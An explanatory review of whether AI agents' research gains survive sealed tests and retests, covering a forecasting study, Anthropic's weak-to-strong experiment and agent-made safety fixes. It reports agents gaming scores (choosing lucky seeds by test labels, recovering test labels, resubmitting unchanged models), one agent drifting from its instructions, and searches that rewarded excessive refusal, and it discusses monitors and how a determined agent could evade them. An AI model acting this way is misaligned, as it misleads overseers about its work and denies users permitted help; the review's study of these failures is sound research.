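Sealing a random half of an old benchmark doesn't show whether a gain extends beyond that benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had never seen in any form. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. A test on a sealed second half would have confirmed the full 20-point gain, even though much of it was specific to MuSR.

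That experiment used a high proportion of duplicates. When only four in every 10,000 training items were duplicates, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. This rise shows only what such contamination could add to a score, because they found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's real data. Olmo 3 also scored near chance on their main comparison benchmark for MuSR, which was so hard that a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

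To find semantic duplicates, a program first converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar texts close together. A language model then judges whether the closest pairs are duplicates. The embedding step took about two days on eight H100 processors for 260 GB of text, or 1.5 processor-hours per gigabyte. That text included all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of its pretraining data. Outsiders can't run this check on most commercial models because the training data is secret.

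Retesting a gain doesn't require the full search. If the baseline and the candidate start from the same pretrained model, contamination from pretraining raises both scores, and much of it cancels in the difference. Training data that the agent adds is a greater danger because contamination in it raises only the candidate's score. Embedding a few gigabytes of added data would take a few processor-hours, although the judge may still have to read 100 pairs for each sealed item.

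Ning and colleagues could check their agent's added data more easily, by comparing chemical formulas. They let the agent add data only on tasks where a formula identifies the material well enough to find exact overlaps.

### A forecasting study with a sealed period

The agent's pretraining data may include the sealed data, even if the training data for the model it builds doesn't. This is a particular concern in economics, where the test data is often recent history. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts autoresearch to forecasting and adds a sealed set at the end.

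The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. The simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. An earlier study had proposed a method that selects forecasters and gives them nearly equal weights, but it offered no practical way to set the method's two tuning parameters in real time. Shin asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to find a way to do this.

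Shin let the agent edit one script. A fixed evaluator scored each version on 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016. For each forecast, it gave the script only data from before that quarter. A log recorded every attempt, including failures. Shin ran three independent searches and collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only after they had finished, so no test file existed for the agent to find during the search. He then scored the final scripts on these 36 quarters.

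| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 232 | 228 | 201 |
| Change in error against the simple average, search period | −14.2% | −49.0% | −19.2% |
| Change in error, sealed period | −5.5% | −18.9% | +8.9% |
| Surviving share | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.46 |
| Change in error, sealed period without 2020 | −13.9% | −26.1% | +16.5% |
| One-sided p-value, full sealed period | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

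Two of the three methods still beat both the simple average and the best methods from the earlier study, but they kept only about two-fifths of their original gains. Run 3 did worse than the simple average.

These results are suggestive at best. None of the p-values is below 0.1, and the four quarters of 2020, when the pandemic hit, account for 87% of the simple average's total squared error over the sealed period. Shin also rebuilt the dataset from current sources, which changed the old growth figures by an average of only 0.08 percentage points. With the rebuilt data, Run 3's error in the sealed period went from 8.9% above the simple average's to 3.8% below it, while the results for Runs 1 and 2 barely changed.

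Simpler versions of each method help to explain which gains held up in the sealed period. Most of Run 2's advantage came from correcting each forecast by 80% of the most recent error. Without this correction, the improvement in the sealed period shrank from 18.9% to 1.0%. In Run 3, the agent had blended in a second forecasting method late in the search. The blend helped on the old data, but the versions without it did better in the sealed period. A later search that starts from Run 2's correction because it worked here will need a new sealed period.

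A sealed test set can confirm that a method works, but not that it is the method the researcher asked for. Shin had told the agent to tune the existing method and not to combine it with others. According to the log, all three runs drifted away from that instruction when progress slowed, and Run 2 ended up with a largely different method. The same instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas.

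Shin acknowledges that Opus 4.6 may have learned about the sealed period in training. The model never saw the file, but its training data probably included a great deal about the 2020 recession and the recovery, which could have influenced the methods it tried. Shin recommends removing the agent's internet access, which prevents it from downloading the data but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

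### Newer data and outside custodians

The most reliable protection against memorization is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff. Such data is fairly easy to get for programming problems, because contests constantly publish new ones. For quarterly growth figures this is impractical, since another 36 quarters would take nine years. Data that is fresh for one model may also be in the next model's training set. A later date rules out an exact copy in the training data, but not a semantic duplicate, so a new problem can still have a solution the model has already seen.

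Newer data may also differ from the old data for reasons unrelated to overfitting, as the pandemic quarters did. Scoring the baseline on the same items helps, but a gain that was real when the agent found it may still disappear if conditions have changed.

A third party can also hold the test data. NIST, the US standards agency, has launched a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on data they can't see. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics and video events as the first subjects. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, participants will learn how their models compare with others on the same metrics, and the agency will ensure that nobody trains on the evaluation data.

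An outside custodian removes the developers' temptation to look at the test data and makes a reliable log easier to keep. However, the developers must hand over their model and accept the custodian's tasks, which may not match their claim. Custody also doesn't stop a developer from submitting a new version every week and receiving a score each time, which turns the hidden data into a search set. One US archive of medical images withholds about 20% of its collection and can draw a different test set for each evaluation, but developers may still gradually learn the withheld images if these sets overlap.

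### Is the sealed data wasted?

Labelled data is expensive, but sealing a fifth of it hinders the agent less than it might seem to. With 10,000 labelled items, sealing 2,000 makes cross-validation scores on the other 8,000 about 12% noisier. The candidates also train on less data, but this affects all of them, so it shouldn't change their ranking much.

The rest of the data does not have to be divided again either. Ning and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation for both search and selection, then retrained each winner on all the data outside the sealed set. After the sealed test confirms a recipe, a developer can retrain it on all the data, including the sealed items. Measuring that final model would then require new data, but the sealed score is still evidence for the recipe.

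The objection is much stronger for small datasets. Ning and colleagues sealed 128 of roughly 640 materials, which left a test too small to settle whether their new features helped and kept those materials out of the search. In principle, one could repeat the whole search five times, sealing a different fifth of the data each time, so that every item is sealed once. But this would test how well the agent's search works rather than any single method. Ning and colleagues also reran one finished method on all five splits, which takes far less compute than repeating the search. They don't count this as a second independent test, because four of the five test sets contain items that the search had already used.

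## What happened when agents' weak-to-strong methods were moved to new data and a larger model?

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, the agents' best method scored 0.97 on their main task, but that task had no sealed test set. The evidence on whether the agents' methods work elsewhere comes from three that the researchers tested on new data or a larger model. The best method kept nearly all of its score on mathematics and about half on code. A different method gave no clear improvement on a much larger model.

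### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human. Their set-up needs three models:

1. The *weak teacher* is a small model that learns a task from true labels. It then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
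2. The *strong student* is a larger model that learns only from the teacher's labels.
3. The *ceiling* is the same larger model after training on true labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that copies all the teacher's mistakes also scores 60%, so its PGR is 0. A student that scores 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

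A student can beat its teacher because it often already knows how to do the task from pretraining, and the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But students did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried three changes to the loss function and found none of them convincingly better than the standard one.

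PGR becomes unstable when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. If the gap is 0.1 points, a student that beats its teacher by 1.5 points has a PGR of 15, or 1,500%. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report values as extreme as 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%. In the Anthropic experiment, Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by picking two models with a large performance gap, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours.

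### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and they shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, they reached a score of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Agents that weren't given separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

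The human result is a fair benchmark for known methods after a week of tuning. It doesn't measure what people could invent in 800 hours, because the two researchers weren't trying to invent anything.

The agents had no access to the labels, but they could send predictions to a separate scoring program as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The test data came partly from the same two collections as the training data and partly from two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The PGR covered both parts, so the agents received feedback on the unfamiliar data too. The 0.97 therefore measures performance on data the agents had feedback on during their search.

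Luck could explain part of the winner's score. If the test had 2,000 items, with the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 80% as before, the winner's accuracy would be 79.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, or 0.045 in PGR. Picking the best of 150 equally good candidates would then add about 0.12 to the top score, or less if they made similar mistakes. An error of that size could easily put the wrong method first, since another one scored 0.93, but it couldn't turn 0.23 into 0.97. The agents also had hundreds of hours to adapt to the scores, which could add more.

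Wen and colleagues checked whether the methods kept getting more complicated, which would be one sign of overfitting. Complexity rose with PGR early in the search, then stayed nearly constant while PGR continued to climb. This is mildly reassuring, because a method that needs many tricks is more likely to depend on one dataset. But some ways of inflating a score, such as choosing a lucky seed, add no complexity.

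### Lucky seeds, generation after generation

In what Wen and colleagues describe as an extreme case, an agent repeated the following cycle:

1. It trained the same method with many random seeds.
2. It used the test scores to pick the best of the resulting models.
3. It used that model to train the next generation of models.

Picking the best seed once inflates one score, as in any search over noisy results. Here the agent also used the chosen model to help train later ones, so whatever made it score well could carry over to them. The agent then selected again from a better starting point. Part of that advantage may have been real, since some seeds do produce better models.

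Even a real advantage from choosing seeds by test score would be a problem in this experiment, because weak-to-strong supervision is meant for tasks where nobody has the true labels, and the test scores are computed from true labels. An agent that uses the scores to choose between seeds gets a little strong supervision from each one. Someone who applied the same method to a task that humans can't judge would have no scores to choose by, and could expect only the performance of an average seed.

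The method that scored 0.93 uses many seeds in a legitimate way. It trains 16 models, discards the most extreme predictions for each item and averages the rest, which requires no labels.

Agents also recovered the true labels of some test items. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but that doesn't remove ordinary selection bias from the legitimate methods.

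### From chat to maths and code

Wen and colleagues next applied two methods from the chat task to two other datasets, using the same teacher and student models. The model judges whether answers to mathematics problems are correct in one dataset and whether pieces of code are correct in the other. The researchers allowed themselves to retune settings such as the learning rate, but not to add or remove any part of a method.

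| Method | Chat (search score) | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method by hand | 0.23 | – | about 0.23 |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | – | 0.75 | Made results worse |

(The figure for the best method by hand on code follows from Anthropic's remark that 0.47 was double the human baseline.)

The winner's result on maths is the best evidence that the agents had found a real improvement. They had developed the method on chat data, so it can't have adapted to chance features of the maths test during the search. On code, the winner kept 48% of the advantage over the weak teacher that it had on chat. Its lead over the best method designed by hand fell from 0.74 PGR on chat to about 0.24 on code, so it kept roughly a third of that lead. Both shares are approximate, because a PGR of 0.1 can stand for a different number of accuracy points on each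 dataset.

Retuning makes both retests a little easier to pass. If the researchers chose the settings by their PGR on the new test sets, the results contain some selection bias and depend on true labels that a real user of the method wouldn't have. But a learning rate that suits chat data may be wrong for code, so a retest without any tuning could reject a good method only because of its learning rate.

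Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the strong model's *zero-shot* predictions, meaning its answers before any training on the task. Those predictions are much worse for code than for maths. If this explanation is right, anyone could check in advance whether the method suits a new task by scoring the strong model's zero-shot predictions on a few labelled examples.

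Two methods on two datasets are too few to show how often the agents' ideas transfer. Anthropic describes these two as the highest-scoring methods, and the others could transfer better or worse.

### A different method on Claude Sonnet 4

The last retest applied a method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using Anthropic's training system and preference data. The best configuration improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

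According to Wen and colleagues, the method tested on Sonnet 4 was one that models the teacher's errors and had reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat, not the winner with 0.97. Anthropic's shorter summary, however, says that the company tried the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, also say that the winning method failed in production. Two different methods were moved: the winner to new data with the same small models, and a weaker method to a large model. The shorter accounts make it look as if a single method's gain shrank from 0.97 to 0.94, to 0.47 and finally to nothing. How the winner would do on Sonnet 4 is unknown.

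The 0.78 method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers one answer.
2. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, such as those where the teacher is unsure or the two models disagree.
3. It combines the two opinions by Bayes' rule into a probability that each reply is the better one.
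4. It trains the student on these probabilities, then repeats the correction twice with the student's predictions in place of the untrained model's.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The combined probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the same calculation yields 0.42. The teacher's label then stands, with almost the same confidence as before.

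Wen and colleagues think the problem was that Sonnet 4's base model showed only weak preferences between the production replies, too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they tried only one way of asking, a forced choice between the letters A and B. They could instead have let the model reason before it answered, or compared the probabilities it assigned to the full replies.

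The explanation is plausible and resembles their account of the second method's failure on code, since both methods depend on an untrained model making useful predictions about the task. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and testing it would require asking Sonnet 4 better questions and running the method again. Until someone does that, we can't rule out that the method was partly fitted to the chat data or to the small Qwen models.

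The retest can't separate these possibilities, because it changed the model, the data and the training system together. Running the method on the production data with the Qwen models would show whether the data was responsible, and running it on the original chat data with Sonnet 4 would show whether the model was.

The size of the failure is unclear too. A gain of 0.5 points would be a PGR of 0.25 if the gap between teacher and ceiling was two points, but only 0.05 if it was ten. The gain was within the noise, which is compatible with either no effect or a small real one, so The Decoder's headline that the results "vanished" in production is too strong. But 0.5 points was the best result among the configurations tried, so the true gain is more likely to be smaller than larger.

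### Shortcuts that pass a test on unfamiliar data

Machine learning researchers often test a model on an *out-of-distribution split*, which is data that differs from its training data. If the model has learned a quirk of the training data instead of the task, its score should fall. Wen and colleagues included such a split in all three of their datasets. For maths, the familiar problems came from a large training collection and the unfamiliar ones from the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. For code, the unfamiliar problems were harder ones from the same collection.

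Some of the agents' shortcuts did well on both parts anyway. Picking the most common answer to a maths problem probably works for contest problems too, because wherever a problem comes from, its correct solutions all end in the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to give different answers.

On code, the researchers had collected programs from many different language models so that no single model's style would stand out. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had probably written them, and then which groups contained more correct ones. The researchers had balanced the data so that half of the programs at every difficulty level were correct, which stops a model from guessing by difficulty but not by which model wrote the program. Suppose two models each wrote half of the programs, and one's are correct 70% of the time and the other's 30%. Half of all programs are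 then correct, but accepting everything from the better model and rejecting the rest scores 70% without any understanding of code. If the rates on harder problems are 65% and 35%, the same rule still scores 65% on them.

An out-of-distribution split reveals only the shortcuts that fail under the change it makes. The code split changed the difficulty of the problems, but the shortcut depended on who wrote the solutions. To expose it, the researchers would have needed programs written by humans or by models absent from the training data.

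Because of these findings, Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat preferences, which they had found harder to exploit, and kept maths and code for the retests. The drawback is that both retest datasets had known shortcuts. The agents developed the winning method on chat data, so they had not designed it around the maths shortcut. A student model can still learn this shortcut during training, though. One could check for this by scoring the model separately on problems where the most common answer is wrong.

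Wen and colleagues recommend retesting on entirely new datasets and letting agents search on several datasets from different domains. A larger Anthropic study in August 2026 gave its agents a group of benchmarks for each problem.

### Do methods designed by people transfer any better?

When an agent's method does poorly on a retest, the cause may lie more in the field's methods generally than in agents. Le and colleagues tested weak-to-strong methods from earlier papers in much the same way. They used a Llama model with about one billion parameters to teach one with eight billion, and did the same with a similar pair of Qwen models. They trained each student on one preference dataset, then tested it on others meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. All results are averages over three seeds.

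The basic method, which trains the student directly on the teacher's labels, beat the teacher by 1.48 points on one harmlessness dataset with the Qwen models and by 0.52 points on another, so 35% of its lead survived. A similar share of the agents' winning lead survived on code, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. The method with the PGR of 1,537.5% did worse than its teacher on a different harmlessness dataset, after Le and colleagues deducted any loss on the original data.

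By contrast, a method called SEAM did better against its teacher on new data than on the data it had trained on. In SEAM, the strong model writes a rationale and the weak one picks the label. It scored 15.67 points below its teacher on the original dataset but beat the teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on two other helpfulness datasets. A search guided only by scores on the original dataset would have rejected it.

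Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student towards features of one dataset and away from the more general knowledge it had from pretraining. Their own method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representations drift too far. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it did not solve the problem. A Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3, one of the two chat collections that Anthropic's agents trained on, beat its teacher by 0.33 points on that data but scored 2.61 points below the teacher on another helpfulness dataset.

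Weak-to-strong methods often fail to transfer whether a person or an agent designed them, so the winning method's drop on code is not by itself evidence that agents overfit more than people do. The agents' methods do carry an additional risk of overfitting, because the agents used hundreds of hours of scores to develop them. Measuring that risk would require running the same retests on the agents' methods and the published ones.

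Burns and colleagues guarded against this risk by keeping GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of development, during which they checked their methods against true labels many times. In the final evaluation, they therefore tested the methods on a new model size and new tasks at once. Anthropic's experiment held out two datasets, but its large-model test came afterwards and covered only one method.

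Even a method that worked on every dataset and on Sonnet 4 might not help people supervise a system more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues give two reasons. A future model will probably know human behaviour very well, so it may imitate its teachers' mistakes more easily than today's students do. Today's strong models have also read many human examples of the abilities researchers want to draw out of them, but no such examples exist for abilities beyond the human range. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute cite the Anthropic experiment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) as a case of agents optimising an alignment metric. They argue that people still have to judge how far such results extend beyond the experiment, and that human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong.

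## Do agents' fixes for safety failures hold on benchmarks they never saw?

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on a larger Anthropic experiment, in which agents trained small open models to stop deceiving users, complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and misbehaving in eight other ways. The agents' best methods beat the original models on hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. They also did so in almost all of the simulated conversations that followed, and on larger models. But a fix can lose most of its gain and still beat the original model. On the two failures the researchers audited most closely, one fix kept about all of its gain and the other kept about a third.

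### Scoring several benchmarks at once

The ten failures include sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one model with two to seven billion parameters. They had up to 48 hours, shared a leaderboard and could build on each other's code. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test items, and the rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers.

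For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. The best sycophancy method, for example, closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its total was 26.4%, so it must have closed only about 8.2% on the third:

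(0.677 × 0.333 × 0.082)^(1/3) = 0.264

An ordinary average would have been 36%. If the method hadn't improved the third benchmark at all, its total would have been zero.

Requiring progress on every benchmark makes it harder to win by exploiting a quirk of one of them, but it also makes the total sensitive to luck on the weakest one. These benchmarks have about 200 items on average. If the original model scored 50% on the third sycophancy benchmark, one standard error of luck there would close about 7% of the gap, enough to raise the total from 26% to 32%. The winner was also the best of about 150 candidates, so its score probably includes some luck. But luck can't explain the highest totals. On deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% across several searches.

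The agents outscored 28 safety researchers on all seven failures for which people proposed methods. But that comparison used the search benchmarks, and the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, so it's no evidence about whose methods transfer better.

| Failure | Gap closed in the search | What changes in the hidden benchmark | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
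| Reward hacking | 96% | Domain | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | Domain | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Domain and format | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Domain | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Domain and format | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Scenario | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Scenario | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Domain | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Domain | 2 times |
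| Sycophancy | 26% | Domain | 2 times |

### Scenario, domain and format

When only the *scenario* changes, the search and the hidden test use different parts of one benchmark. For power seeking, the agents searched on some of the text adventures in the MACHIAVELLI collection, and the hidden test used others. When the *domain* changes, the hidden test uses a different dataset. For hallucination, the agents searched on benchmarks that check whether a source supports a model's claims, and the hidden benchmark tested whether a model could recognise inconsistent summaries. When the *format* changes, the task itself is different. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark, InjecAgent, tests a model that is using tools.

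Changing only the scenario is the weakest test, because the question style and scoring stay much the same. A model that has adapted to MACHIAVELLI's style may do well on the benchmark's other games without being less inclined to seek power elsewhere. The gains on the unseen half of the MuSR puzzles were misleading in the same way.

Even the stricter tests are narrower than the names of the failures suggest. The researchers required each hidden benchmark to involve the same cause of failure as the search benchmarks. For deception, this was lying under pressure, so the test can't show whether the fix also reduces lying on instruction.

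If no method had any effect beyond its search benchmarks, all ten would beat the original model by chance only about once in 1,000 tries. At least some of the gains therefore carried over. But an improvement of one or two points counts as much here as an improvement of 40.

### A narrow fix that passed the hidden test

Chen and colleagues tested whether the methods were general because the agents had searched on several benchmarks. They gave one team of agents a single prompt injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. They then tested this method on the two Tensor Trust benchmarks that the main search had also used. It made the model worse on one, closing −11.9% of the gap, and barely changed it on the other, closing 2.0%.

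However, the narrow method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main experiment's hidden benchmark, which is included in the same chart. Its surviving share on that benchmark alone was 0.98. InjecAgent may resemble Open Prompt Injection more than Tensor Trust does, since Tensor Trust's attacks come from an online game. Anyone who used only InjecAgent to check whether the fix generalized would have wrongly concluded that it did.

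This result also weakens the argument for searching on several benchmarks. The main search did well on Tensor Trust, but it had been optimising its scores on that benchmark. InjecAgent is the only one of the four benchmarks that neither search used, and the narrow method did very well on it.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that optimisation in automated research concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. A search on benchmarks can likewise leave a model's remaining failures where no benchmark tests for them.

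A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave better support. Each of three eight-agent teams searched on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then checked each team's winning method on three scores the team hadn't used in its search. On average, these scores stayed within 0.03 of the original model's, and for every team one rose and two fell.

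Chen and colleagues explain in a caption that one of the three scores measures how many harmless requests the model answers, not how safe it is. A loss of helpfulness could therefore cancel out a gain in safety in the average. Even so, every winner must have scored lower on at least one of the two unfamiliar safety benchmarks.

Scoring on a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing too much. On HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected for this reason closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

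### Retesting in simulated conversations

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool in which AI agents test how another model behaves in many situations. For the August retest, an auditing agent received a short description of each failure and invented scenarios that might provoke it, such as a new disguise for a harmful request. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns. A judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

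The agents' methods scored better than the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers also audited methods lower on the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn conversations each.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
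| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audit, the winning prompt injection method closed 86% of the gap to the safest possible rating of 1 (6.6 of 7.7 points), compared with 79% on the search benchmarks. The deception method closed only 28% in the audit, about a third of the 82% it had closed in the search. The audit and search scales aren't strictly comparable, because Petri's judge counts only the worst moment of a conversation, but a model rated 5.7 is still far from honest under pressure.

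For both failures, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the search benchmarks may improve behaviour elsewhere only to a limited extent, the small models and short training runs may prevent better results, or the benefits may continue but diminish. Selection bias in the search scores could also contribute. However, the audit wasn't precise enough to rule out a small advantage for the winner. On deception, the margin of error for the difference between the two methods is about 0.9 points.

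One deception method at the bottom of the leaderboard had a slightly positive search score but made the model significantly worse in the audit. A method that produces a small gain on the search benchmarks may therefore actually be harmful.

Two further searches accepted only unusual ideas, and their results show that the search score can be an unreliable predictor of performance in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, the unusual winner closed 34% of the gap, against 23% for the ordinary one, but it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the original model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41%, yet the unusual one was much safer in the audit. Each search ran only once, and the researchers found that repeated sycophancy searches can give quite different results, so the difference between 34% and 23% may be chance.

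### Which retest was independent?

The researchers took the leading three methods and picked the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark to test on Petri, so the method they tested wasn't always the top one. For that choice, the hidden benchmark was a selection set and Petri was the independent test. This doesn't affect the result that all ten methods beat the original model, because that result uses the top method from each search.

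The retest on larger models is slightly less independent, because it used the same hidden benchmarks that had helped to choose the methods. This should matter little, since picking the best of three equally good methods adds at most about three points on 200 items.

The gains persisted in all ten cases where the researchers moved to a larger model. In four of those cases they also switched to a different model family, for example from Llama to Phi for power seeking. Each move meant running the whole method again, so the gains are less likely to come from a lucky training run. Most methods build their training data from the model's own answers, which makes them easy to apply to a new model.

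However, the largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters. Moving the weak-to-strong method to Claude Sonnet 4 was a much bigger change.

### What did the fixes cost?

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability. They measured this with 300 exam questions from MMLU, 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. A method failed if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's.

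This rule is lenient. With 200 items and an accuracy of 70%, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so two intervals of ±1.96 standard errors stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 12.7 points. A direct test of the difference would detect a gap of 9.0 points (1.96 × √2 standard errors), and an item-by-item comparison could detect even smaller losses. Chen and colleagues calculate that their check misses drops of up to 11 to 13 points, and acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse but can't show that nothing was lost.

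Instruction-following fell for all ten winners. For five of them, including the fixes for deception and jailbreaks, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, and a direct test would probably have rejected some of these methods. The reward hacking fix, which had the highest search score, also lost 10 points on arithmetic. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they involve only five original models, but ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The true losses may be slightly larger than measured, because the check removed methods that scored badly on it by chance.

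Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. A user might well accept a small loss in exchange for a model that resists prompt injection, but a 10-point drop in instruction-following would be noticeable.

### When Petri is the search score

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix safety failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

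Petri scores guided this search, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent retest. The 65% is the best of more than 50 search scores, while the released model wasn't a candidate in that search. A fair comparison would measure both models on a different test, such as the public benchmarks from the main experiment, although a model this capable may already do very well on many of them. Chen and colleagues also caution that they measured only ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's normal alignment training.

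Searching for higher Petri scores can produce models that refuse harmless requests. The researchers ran week-long searches on two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, again using Petri as the search score. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48.0% of the gap, but they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check closed only 21.6%. Excessive refusals affected 69 of the 73 submissions they rejected on that model. The researchers had anticipated the problem and measured refusals from the start. They would not have caught an undesirable change in the winning model if nobody had thought to measure it.

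### Resubmitting an unchanged model

After the main searches, an AI monitor read the agents' records and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, because a rerun of a method that already worked well got a lucky score, and none became a reported winner.

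Resubmission is the simplest form of selection bias, and keeping the first score or averaging all of them removes the incentive. But an agent can get almost the same benefit, without breaking any rule, by slightly changing a learning rate and submitting the result as a new method. The count of 26 is therefore a poor measure of how much luck affects the leaderboards.

The monitor relied partly on what agents wrote in their reasoning. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could overfit the hidden data or tamper with the scoring. The hidden benchmarks were in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. This is better protection than a monitor that looks for cheating afterwards.

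### An earlier agent that wrote its own test

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published five months before the August study, describes an agent that repairs a model from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent invents categories of similar requests and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each. It sets aside about a tenth of the categories as a test, choosing categories that differ from the training data. With 50 to 60 categories, this test has only 100 to 120 harmful requests.

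The repaired seven-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 5.3% of the time on the sycophancy version of this test. Zhang and colleagues also used two published benchmarks that the agent hadn't written. Sycophancy fell from 68.0% to 42.0% on one, and political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4% on the other. By the August study's measure, the repairs closed 38% and 45% of the gap. Both gains are large and well outside the margins of error. But the repaired model looks much worse with a 42% failure rate on an outside benchmark than with 5.3% on the agent's own test, even allowing for different definitions of failure.

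The categories unfamiliar to the agent may not have been especially hard either. A simpler method that the researchers tried against one type of jailbreak failed on 19% of requests from familiar categories and 12.7% from unfamiliar ones. The difference could be chance with so few requests, but a harder test should produce a higher failure rate.

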